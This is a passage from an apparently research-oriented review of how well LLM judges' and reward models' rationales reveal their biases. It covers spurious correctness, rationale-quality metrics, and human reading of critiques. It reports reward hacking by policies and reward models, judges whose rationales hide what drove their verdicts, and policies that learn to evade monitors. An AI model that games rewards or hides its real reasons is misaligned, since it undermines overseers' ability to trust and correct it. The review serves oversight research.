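A more serious problem occurs when the judge doesn't begin with a verdict, which happened in 12% to 49% of pairs with three Qwen3 judges. Villuri and colleagues forced a verdict from the first token in 924 such cases. Swapping the order of the responses changed 89.7% of these verdicts, compared with 47.5% of the verdicts the same judges reached after writing out their reasoning. The forced verdicts mostly favored whichever response came first, and the judge's later reasoning would be unlikely to mention that cause.

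### Reasoning first doesn't guarantee a full account

There is good evidence that reasoning affects the verdict when the judge writes it first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves before deciding with the same judges told to give only a decision. The judges were less consistent without the explanation on both the easy and the hard test sets.

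*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use the probabilities of the verdict word to tell whether judges had seriously considered a verdict of "conflicting evidence" before choosing another. It abandoned the method because the judges had already committed to a verdict in their reasoning and were only copying it out when they wrote that word. This means that the reasoning is the right place for a reader of logs to look for where the judge chose its verdict.

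A model's reasoning can influence its verdict and still omit other factors that influenced it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in seven language models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software proposes features that might matter, tests whether each one changes the decisions, and checks whether the models' step-by-step reasoning cites it as a justification. They found that Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the writing affected decisions even though the reasoning did not cite them.

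These models were making decisions about people, not grading responses, but a policy can learn to produce features like formality. To apply the method to a reward model, a developer could have a language model propose features from the policy's responses, edit them in or out, and flag any that move the score without appearing in the rationales.

*Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' own values affect their answers to estimation questions. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, so the researchers warn against concluding from this pattern that longer reasoning reduces bias.

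A judge that behaved this way would spend longer checking a score that conflicted with its preferences than one that matched them. Each step of its reasoning could be accurate even though the bias affected when it stopped checking. No single rationale would reveal this, but plotting reasoning length against score might.

Reasoning models also show older biases, such as favoring their own responses. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 both gave their own responses higher win rates than reference judgments did. This preference wasn't necessarily weaker than in ordinary language models.

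### From labels to training logs

A judge in a training run normally sees no labels about authors or dates, but the policy can write its own. A response might begin "As a board-certified physician" or claim to reflect the latest guidelines. If the judge rewarded such phrases but rarely mentioned them in its rationales, as GPT-4o did with the "expert" label, the policy would learn to use them. Counting the phrases in the responses could still reveal the pattern. A judge does sometimes disclose what misled it. When an essay refusal deceived Liu and colleagues' gold judge, the judge openly relied on a rule the response had invented.

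The biases that matter most in training are toward features of the response itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and compared models' preferences with people's. Reward models that return a number and language-model judges were both skewed toward the altered responses. The reward models' mismatch with people was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but about 15% for structure. A judge that favors vague answers is unlikely to give vagueness as its reason, and may well call the answer balanced.

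The age of the judges in the label studies only partly limits how relevant the results are to training. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o date from 2024, and better models have replaced them as general assistants. But training runs need millions of verdicts, so developers often use cheap or small judges, like the GPT-4o-mini in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Tapwal and colleagues' judges are of about that class. The rates still can't be used as estimates for a reward model trained to reason about a rubric, which behaves differently and has a narrower task.

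Before a training run, a developer can measure the naming rate of the judge it will use. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) provides a suitable benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which starts from 500 pairs for each type of bias and changes an irrelevant attribute while keeping response quality the same. For biases other than length, it also controls response length so that length doesn't affect the result. The developer would run the judge on both versions, keep only the cases in which the verdict changed, and count the rationales that name the attribute. Counting only these cases avoids the ambiguity in the published acknowledgment rates.

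Suppose padding changes 60 verdicts and 12 of their rationales mention length or repetition. The estimated naming rate is 20% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 32%). If the same bias affected 5% of the records in a training log, a developer would need to read between 190 and 500 random records for a 95% chance of finding a rationale that mentions length or repetition. If none of the 60 rationales had mentioned either, the naming rate could still be as high as 5%, and the developer would do better to track length directly.

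Such a test covers only the biases someone thought to plant. It should include at least one that the judge could defend as a reason for its score, such as fake citations, and one that it couldn't, such as padding, because a judge that often names the first may rarely name the second. The developer should also repeat the test when the policy's style changes, since the judges in the label studies often named a cue on one kind of text and hardly ever named the same cue on another.

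## Measuring rationales against the reasons people give

Comparing a judge's reasons with the reasons people gave for preferring one of the same two responses can reveal bad reasons that nobody anticipated, which a test with planted biases cannot do. The comparison measures whether the judge's reasons are sound, but not whether they are faithful to how it reached its judgment.

### Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

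Lai and colleagues call a verdict spuriously correct if it picks the right response but its rationale misses the reference reasons:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reasons / all correct verdicts

The comparison used three benchmarks of response pairs with known preferences. In HelpSteer3, people explained their preferences in writing, and Gemini 3 Pro merged these comments into one reference rationale per pair. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, contain only preference labels, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote reasons to support each label.

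Gemini 3 Pro also graded the judges' rationales. It picked out the decisive points in the reference, such as a calculation error, and checked whether the rationale explicitly mentioned them. A vague remark that one response is more detailed doesn't pass.

RRM-32B, a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, prefers the right response in 74.7% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, but 59.0% of these correct verdicts are spurious. The share of all its verdicts that are right for the right reason is therefore

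0.747 × (1 − 0.590) = 0.306

or 30.6%. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model less than half the size, has almost the same accuracy, 74.1%. Only 40.0% of its correct verdicts are spurious, so 44.5% of its verdicts are right for the right reason.

Unsound rationales would be very common in a log from either model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques. If that is true here, about 69% of RRM-32B's rationales on these pairs and 56% of Qwen3-14B's are unsound, and more than half of the unsound ones accompany a correct verdict. A single unsound rationale is therefore not a reason for concern, but a developer could compare the overall rate with another reward model's.

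### What happened to the policies

Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy, with the same prompts and settings. A response earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to a reference response and −1 otherwise. Responses that were much longer than the reference also got −1, so a simple preference for longer responses probably doesn't explain the results.

The training reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of mathematics, science, coding and general instructions, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B declined. Accuracy alone would have slightly favored RRM-32B. Spurious correctness indicated the better choice before training began, which is the strongest evidence so far that rationales can reveal a problem that accuracy does not show.

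However, the warning came from a benchmark, not from reading the failing run's log. Lai and colleagues suggest that the policy exploited superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded, but the comparison doesn't show which ones. The two reward models also differ in size and training, so their rationales may not explain the whole difference.

Lai and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which allow a closer comparison. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version was trained on correct verdicts alone. The other, which they call R-Align, earned a reward only if its verdict was correct and a grading model also accepted its rationale. The table shows the HelpSteer3 results and the average test score of a policy trained with each reward model. The policy scored 53.9 before training. The figure for RRM-32B's policy is inferred from Lai and colleagues' published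 correlations.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right for the right reason | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | About 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
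| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

The clearest comparison is between the two trained versions of Qwen3-8B, which had the same starting model and training data and differ in accuracy by less than one point on all three benchmarks. The version with sounder rationales led to a policy that scored 2.1 points higher. Qwen3-14B trained on verdicts is a small exception, since its rationales were worse than the original model's but its policy did slightly better.

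Across all seven reward models, the share of verdicts that are right for the right reason correlates with the policy's score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlates with it at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of this difference comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the first measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for the second. The first still predicts the policy's score better, but six reward models built from two base models are too few to say by how much.

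### How good the reference reasons are

Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded the matches, so the measure may favor judges that reason like Gemini 3 Pro. Its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, 5.6%, is the lowest in the study. But two judges from other companies also did well with their reasoning modes on, GPT-5 at 11.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 12.5%.

Lai and colleagues had people grade 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales from HelpSteer3, and Gemini 3 Pro's grades agreed well with the human grades (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The sample is small. The human graders also compared the rationales with Gemini 3 Pro's references, so this tests Gemini's grading but not its references.

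The references for the two label-only benchmarks are more doubtful than the HelpSteer3 references, which start from what people wrote. For the label-only benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro had to justify a label it was given, using minor factors such as formatting if it found no important difference, so the resulting references may themselves be rationalizations.

The result also depends on the method. Lai and colleagues found that 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 were spurious, while Wang, Wang and colleagues, who also used human comments from HelpSteer3, found 26.1%. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing judges within one study than for estimating how often a judge reasons badly.

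Wang, Wang and colleagues found that two language models judged critiques more accurately when they could compare the main points with a person's. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 73% of the time when it judged them directly and 92% of the time when it made the comparison. The cheaper GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large enough to matter for anyone who plans to have a model audit a log of rationales without human references.

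### Counting shared reasons

A single pass or fail for each rationale doesn't show how much of the human reasoning the judge recovered. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a score called rationale consistency. GPT-5 split the human comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate reasons, three to seven per pair. It kept concrete criticisms, such as a missing product name, and dropped vague or contradictory remarks.

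Each judge then listed its five most important reasons before giving a verdict, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well they matched the human ones. A judge's reason can count toward only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't match several. The score for one pair is

total score of the best one-to-one matching / number of human reasons

and rationale consistency is the average over all pairs. Of 19 language models, even the best reached only about 0.4. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

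In one example, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100. Response A offered slogans with hashtags. Response B offered slogans under a heading that labeled them as fewer than 100 characters. Human annotators preferred B because A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, although they noted that B never mentioned playing in advance.

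Both judges also preferred B. The o3 rationale contained three of the four human reasons, including that A broke the limit. The o3-mini rationale contained none of them. It listed B's emoji and the heading announcing the limit as strengths, and A's failure to mention a character count as a weakness.

The heading happened to be true, so the verdict was right, and comparing it with the correct label would have revealed no error. But the rationale suggests a way to exploit the judge. If o3-mini accepts such a heading as proof, a policy could write it above slogans of any length. To test this, a developer who saw the rationale in a log could put the heading above 150-character slogans and score them again. Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge made a similar mistake when it accepted a policy's invented rule as real.

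Wang, Liu and colleagues report that the scores hardly change when a different model does the matching. The ranking of judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs for which other annotators gave reasons. But a judge gets no credit for a true and relevant reason that the annotators didn't mention. A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's reasons would match another's.

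### Checking a rationale without human reasons

During a training run, the policy has only just written the responses, so there are no human reasons to compare with the judge's. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, treat each rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should justify its verdict without any outside reference. Language models split the argument into claims and help to score it in three ways, each from 0 to 1:

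- **Truth:** whether the claims are accurate and follow from one another. (Sun and colleagues call this soundness, but it's narrower than giving the right reasons.)
- **Coverage:** whether the claims address the important differences between the responses. Another model lists these differences without seeing the rationale.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, given the weight of each criterion.

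The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score pulls it down even if the others are high.

In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives the correct answer, 6.62 hours, and response B gives about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two judgments favor A. One identifies the conversion error and has a quality score of 0.98. The other contains the false claim that five minutes is correct, and favors A mainly for its presentation. It scores 1.0 for decision support because its stated conclusions favor A, but only 0.23 for truth and 0.5 for coverage, so its overall quality score is 0.49.

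Sun and colleagues tested the scores by editing 2,000 judgments. They counted an edit as detected if the score fell by more than 0.05.

| Edit to the judgment | Truth | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence replaced by invented details | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key points removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed, rationale unchanged | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

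The results show that one check isn't enough, because a rationale can be entirely true but leave out the decisive error, or make a good case for one response even though the model then chooses the other. Omissions were the hardest to detect, partly because it's difficult to know what the rationale should have mentioned. GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important differences for this study, found only 29% of the issues that people had listed for 500 examples, and the larger GPT-4o found 30%.

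These detection rates would probably be lower in a training log. Sun and colleagues compared each edited judgment with its original, but a developer would have only one version of each judgment and would need a fixed threshold. The combined score also fell by more than 0.05 after 16.5% to 20.5% of the harmless edits, which only added true statements. So if invented evidence were rare, most flagged records would be false alarms, as with automatic tags for rare reasons. The checker could still help a developer choose which records to read.

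Sun and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to what happens in a training run. They changed an important fact about one response in each of 1,000 pairs, then asked the judge for a new rationale. Llama-3.1-8B repeated a claim that the edit had made false in 34.0% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 30.5%. After training on judgments ranked partly by certificate quality, the rates fell to 11.1% and 7.3%. An ordinary small judge may therefore keep repeating a familiar criticism even after the policy has fixed the problem.

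A rationale that changes with the response must depend on the response in some way, but the verdict may still depend on something else. Sun and colleagues say that their tests don't establish faithfulness. Measures of spurious correctness and rationale consistency don't establish it either. None of these measures would have caught the judges that followed date labels if those judges had stated good reasons.

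### How training on verdicts affects the reasons

Training that rewards only correct verdicts never favors a careful reason over a superficial one that leads to the same verdict. A judge that guesses between two responses earns the reward half the time. Suppose a reward model writes eight judgments of one pair under GRPO and six of them are correct. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of about 0.54, whether it found a factual error or praised the formatting. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero.

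Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so invalid reasoning rarely leads to the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues confirmed this for several models, and found that the same models reached the right answer through invalid reasoning far more often when they compared two responses.

Training on verdicts can make rationales worse, though it doesn't always. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, it lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model apparently stopped checking details because cues that took less work led to correct verdicts about as often. In Lai and colleagues' study, the same kind of training raised spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9% for Qwen3-14B but slightly lowered it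 for Qwen3-8B.

The change also makes a log harder to search. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared critiques from two models, one trained on verdicts and one also rewarded for resembling human critiques. The first used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, often words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while the second used 4,436, with more words like "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable". If most rationales in a log describe the winner as clear and comprehensive, tagging them by reason won't separate the good verdicts from the bad.

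### Rewarding the reasons too

The obvious remedy is to reward good reasons as well as correct verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for the verdict, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, by a score for the reasons, which is higher when those that match people's reasons come early in the judge's list. If people gave four reasons and the judge matches two, its reasons score 0.5 when the matches come first and second, but only about 0.42 when they come first and third. This training raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. On creative writing, rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, so most of the improvement didn't carry over to the new kind of text.

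Sun and colleagues train a judge without reference reasons. When all of its sampled verdicts on a pair are correct, they train it to prefer the best-justified judgment to the worst. This also made its reasons more like people's, although it saw no human reasons during training.

A model can hack a reward for reasons, as it can any other reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues first rewarded their model for the share of human criticisms that its critique covered. The model learned to write very many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. They then switched to a measure that also penalizes criticisms no person made. After long training on this measure, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its critiques became extremely long, and its reward for reasons rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. They fixed this by having the grading model check for repeated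 arguments first.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding their model only for its reasons. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning, since it got no reward for correct verdicts. A reader could at least notice this, because the reasons support one response and the model picks the other.

### Whether better reasons could hide errors

Training could also improve the reasons a judge gives without changing what drives its verdicts, which would be more worrying. Suppose a judge favors long answers and says that the winner is more detailed. Training on reasons teaches it to find a real mistake in the shorter answer and cite that instead, but length still decides the verdict. The rationale is now sound, so a developer who reads it loses the only clue to this bias. Wong and colleagues found a similar problem with policies, which can learn to evade a monitor that penalizes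 them.

The main reply is that policies trained with these reward models improved, which shouldn't happen if the reward models still followed length or formatting and merely cited better reasons. Lai and colleagues' results support this reply, as do two other studies. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that rewarding the reward model for its reasons as well as its verdicts raised their policy's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2 from 62.0% to 69.1%. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' study, the policy trained with the reason-rewarded model won 52.3% of its comparisons and wrote shorter responses than the policy trained with the verdict-only model, which won 39.4%.

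This evidence is weaker than it looks, because language models judged many of the tests, including Arena-Hard-V2, on which Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy scored well. Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained their policy for only 100 steps, far fewer than the deceptive policy needed before its scores rose steeply.

Tests with known answers are more convincing. Lai and colleagues trained policies with their two versions of Qwen3-8B. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the policy trained with the R-Align version solved 64.2%, and the one trained with the verdict-only version solved 58.3%. The policy had solved 67.6% before training, so both scores fell, but the score fell less with the version that gave sounder rationales. On a coding test, the R-Align policy scored 51.5%, slightly above its starting score, while the other policy's score fell to 47.4%.

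Better policies show that the reward has improved, but its remaining errors may be harder to find. Suppose training on reasons halves the share of records with a certain error, from 5% to 2.5%, but the share of those records whose rationale names the error drops from 20% to 2%. The run is better, but a developer would need to read about 6,000 random records, up from about 300, for a 95% chance of finding a rationale that names the error.

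Some evidence suggests that causes of a verdict can remain hidden. When Sun and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, Lai and colleagues' R-Align version of Qwen3-8B changed its choice in 28% of pairs, compared with 32% for the original model. Random sampling probably explains some of these changes. But if the order does affect the verdict, even a sound rationale leaves out part of the cause if it mentions only the merits of the two responses. Sun and colleagues' own training reduced the figure for Qwen3-8B to 19%, so some ways of training on reasons may also weaken an influence that the rationales don't name.

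A direct test would measure the naming rate for the same planted bias before and after training on reasons. If the bias shrinks and the naming rate holds steady, the training helps both the policy and the person reading the log. Until someone has run that test on a reward model, its developer would be prudent to keep at least one measure of its rationales out of the training reward, so that training doesn't directly reward the model for passing the check the developer relies on.

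## Studies of people reading critiques

A developer reading a log has to notice wrong verdicts without being told the right ones. In studies where people judged single answers with a model's help, critiques that pointed out flaws usually helped, while explanations that defended an answer often made people accept it even when it was wrong.

### Clear rationales for wrong verdicts

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better response or called a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The annotator also wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve language-model judges then compared the same pairs.

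To find out what readers can learn from a judge's rationales, members of the research team read 390 of them in English, Norwegian and Urdu. About half accompanied verdicts that disagreed with the human annotator's. Without seeing the instruction or the responses, the readers marked each rationale as favoring A, favoring B, a tie, or impossible to tell. As a control, they read 75 reasons written by people and identified the writer's preference in 99% of them.

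When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. They marked most of the rest as impossible to tell. When the verdict was right, they inferred it from 85%. Rationales were therefore about as clear for wrong verdicts as for right ones. If 10% of the verdicts in a log are wrong, a verdict whose rationale clearly supports it still has about a 10% chance of being wrong.

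A rationale that contradicts its own conclusion would be a warning, but the readers flagged only about seven of the judges' 390 rationales (1.8%) for giving reasons that clearly favored a different answer.

Readers in the study had instructions to follow the rationale, give priority to any stated conclusion and not check facts, so the study didn't test whether they could detect errors. The 2% was bound to be low because a rationale can hardly support two different verdicts at once. In the fever example, "met, the answer mentions a doctor" clearly supports the credit, but anyone who compares it with the criterion can see that the reason is bad.

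The stated conclusions don't explain the whole result, because the arguments for wrong verdicts mostly supported those verdicts too. Mikhailov and colleagues also removed every sentence containing a word such as "better" or "equally" and had a program infer the verdict from what was left. When the judge was wrong, the program still inferred the judge's verdict from 59% of the rationales and the correct verdict from 22.5%.

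"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work a second person had reviewed. In one pair, the user wanted the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred response A for its richer detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B, because A presented general benefits of online software as unique to this tool. Many people who read only the judge's reason would probably agree with it, but they would have to read both responses to decide who was right.

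A developer reading a training log can likewise rely on the rationale to learn what the judge decided, but has to check its claims against the response to learn whether the decision was right. A second judge can only partly replace this check, because in 8.9% of comparisons the five best judges in the study all gave the same verdict and the annotator rejected it.

### Critiques that point out flaws

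Earlier experiments gave people a model's critique together with the text it criticized. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), researchers at OpenAI asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. The summaries came from a model, from people, or from people who had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Six people reviewed each question, so that each type of summary was reviewed once with a model's critiques and once without. Those given critiques saw up to eight and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

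| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that were valid, misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Across all the summaries, people with assistance reported about 50% more flaws. The share of valid reports hardly changed, so they didn't appear to become much less careful. But because they reported more flaws, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

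McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, tried this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to quote passages from a program and explain what was wrong with them. Most of its training examples were programs in which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed programs either alone or starting from CriticGPT's critique. Those who started from its critique often deleted comments and less often added their own. Raters then compared the critiques without knowing their source.

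CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. On code with natural errors, contractors who started from its critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked without it. The assisted reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. People working alone reported the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, CriticGPT reported the most, and people working with CriticGPT fell in between. McAleese and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the numbers, and they call CriticGPT's rate "still quite high". Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to contain more invented ones, because both counts rise as a critique lists more problems.

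In a test fairly close to auditing a training set, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported one, a person reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave supposedly flawless answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because CriticGPT picked out worse answers or because some reviewers believed in flaws that weren't there.

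These results are encouraging for developers who read logs, but the critiques were meant to point out possible flaws, unlike most logged rationales. Developers are most likely to look for reward hacking in top-scoring responses, and the rationales for those responses explain why they deserve their scores. To get the kind of help these experiments tested, developers would have to ask a separate critic to look for flaws in those responses.

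A critic may leave out important flaws. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognized flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. A judge could likewise lower a score for a flaw it doesn't describe.

### Explanations that defend an answer

Studies of people who receive an answer with an argument for it are closer to the situation of a developer reading a high-scoring record. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made participants more likely to accept a language model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Explanations also made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. A developer who reads a persuasive rationale may similarly be less likely to open the response and check it.

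In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked at which parts of an explanation cause this. They had people check the accuracy of sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working without it. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the people were right 71.3% of the time.

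The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's output for these harder sentences. When people saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better if the AI was right and no worse if it was wrong. When people with this evidence rated the harder sentences and the AI rated the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. These totals imply that the evidence raised accuracy on the harder sentences from 71% to about 85%.

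In a log, the nearest equivalent of such evidence is the passage the judge quotes for each criterion. A developer could read the criterion, the response and that passage, and decide whether the response deserves the credit before looking at the judge's argument and score. This might not help for long, though. As participants in Jain and colleagues' study gained practice, even the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pushed them toward an answer began to lower it.

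Deciding first also has a drawback. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reviews techniques that make people think before they accept a model's answer, and reports that these techniques reduce overreliance but don't make people better at knowing when to rely on the model. A developer who distrusts every rationale will waste time checking good verdicts. The paper proposes measuring explanations by whether they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It finds that explanations improve on that measure only when they include outside information suited to the subject.

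Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5%. The group that saw the model's explanations was also the most likely to recover when the AI's answer was wrong. Explanations by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

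Differences between the tasks may explain much of this disagreement. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to check an argument about it, but checking a claim about the world requires other sources. If so, a rationale should be most useful when the developer can verify it from the record alone, as when it says that a response gives no threshold for seeing a doctor. It should be least useful when the judge claims that a drug dose is correct and the developer doesn't know the dose. People also often don't check claims that they could check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few participants in earlier studies opened the sources offered to them.

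Developers may resist a persuasive explanation better than these participants did. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers labeling subjective material, but it leaves open whether experts would be less susceptible. A developer checking the tags that a model has attached to rationales may also be too ready to agree with a tag they have already seen, so it would be safer to label a sample with the tags hidden.

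### One verdict or a pattern across hundreds

All these experiments ask people to deal with one answer at a time. A developer reading a log needs to notice when the same bad reason recurs in a judge's rationales, and someone can do this well even if they are poor at dealing with single answers. A single remark that an answer is "more detailed" is unremarkable, but if the same remark appears in 200 of 300 rationales, many of them about padded answers, the developer has good reason to test for a length bias.

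However, repetition may not help a reader who finds the reason acceptable. Suppose readers recognize telling rationales only as often as people found the planted flaws in Saunders and colleagues' study, which was 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The earlier estimate of 299 records, for a naming rate of 20%, would then rise to about 660 at the rate with critiques and about 1,100 at the rate without them.

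The tasks differ, so these figures only show how much the reader's attention matters. They also hold only if each rationale that reveals an error gives the reader an independent chance to notice it. A developer who believes that detail always deserves credit will accept the first rationale that rewards it, and probably the next hundred, so reading more doesn't help. Counting how often each reason appears over the training run may still reveal the pattern.

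The closest study of people doing this work is *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024), which describes a tool Google built for developers who compare two models with an automatic judge. A language model condenses the judge's rationales into short points and proposes themes for them, such as "is more concise". The tool counts how often each theme appears in favor of each model. The summary for a pair of responses covers only the ratings on the winning side. If four of six ratings favor response A, the summary omits the rationales for the other two, although a user can still open them. Someone looking for the judge's errors would probably want to start with those two.

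Kahng and colleagues watched six engineers, researchers and data scientists use the tool on their own recent evaluations, in sessions of about 45 minutes. One participant sorted the examples by score and read the responses closely, because the judge isn't always right. The participant noticed that the new model had answered a programming question with code alone, while the older model had added an explanation. Other programming questions showed the same difference. The theme "Provide clear explanations" came up much more often in favor of the older model, which supported the participant's suspicion. Another participant hid the scores and tried to predict them from the responses. A developer might do the same to avoid being swayed by a rationale.

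The sessions show that people can use hundreds of rationales to follow up a suspicion, but they don't measure how well people find errors in a judge. The researchers planted no error and had no comparison group without rationales. The participants were mainly trying to understand their models, and looked at finished evaluations rather than a run in progress. For the programming questions, the idea came from reading responses, and the rationales later supported it.

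None of these studies tests whether people can find a systematic error by reading many rationales, and there seems to be little research on the wider problem of overseeing large volumes of AI output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks in which people verify outputs, and that research has become disconnected from practice.

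An experiment on reward logs would need some logs with a planted bias and some without. A reader who suspects length bias in every log will find every real case, but will also lead developers to repair judges that work properly.

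## Finding errors in reward models that return only a number

A scalar reward model produces no text to read, but a developer can still measure how much a feature affects the score by comparing the scores of two responses that differ only in that feature. However, it is hard to know which feature to test.

### The goblin audit

In late 2025, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a reward that favored metaphors about such creatures.

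The first clear sign came in November, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

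Mentions increased again with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI checked where they occurred. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

This made OpenAI suspect the personality training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

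It's important to compare outputs for the same task. A request for a fantasy story may produce both goblins and high scores, even if the reward model doesn't care about goblins. A GRPO log is well suited to this comparison because it contains several responses to each prompt. For every prompt that has both kinds of response, a developer can calculate

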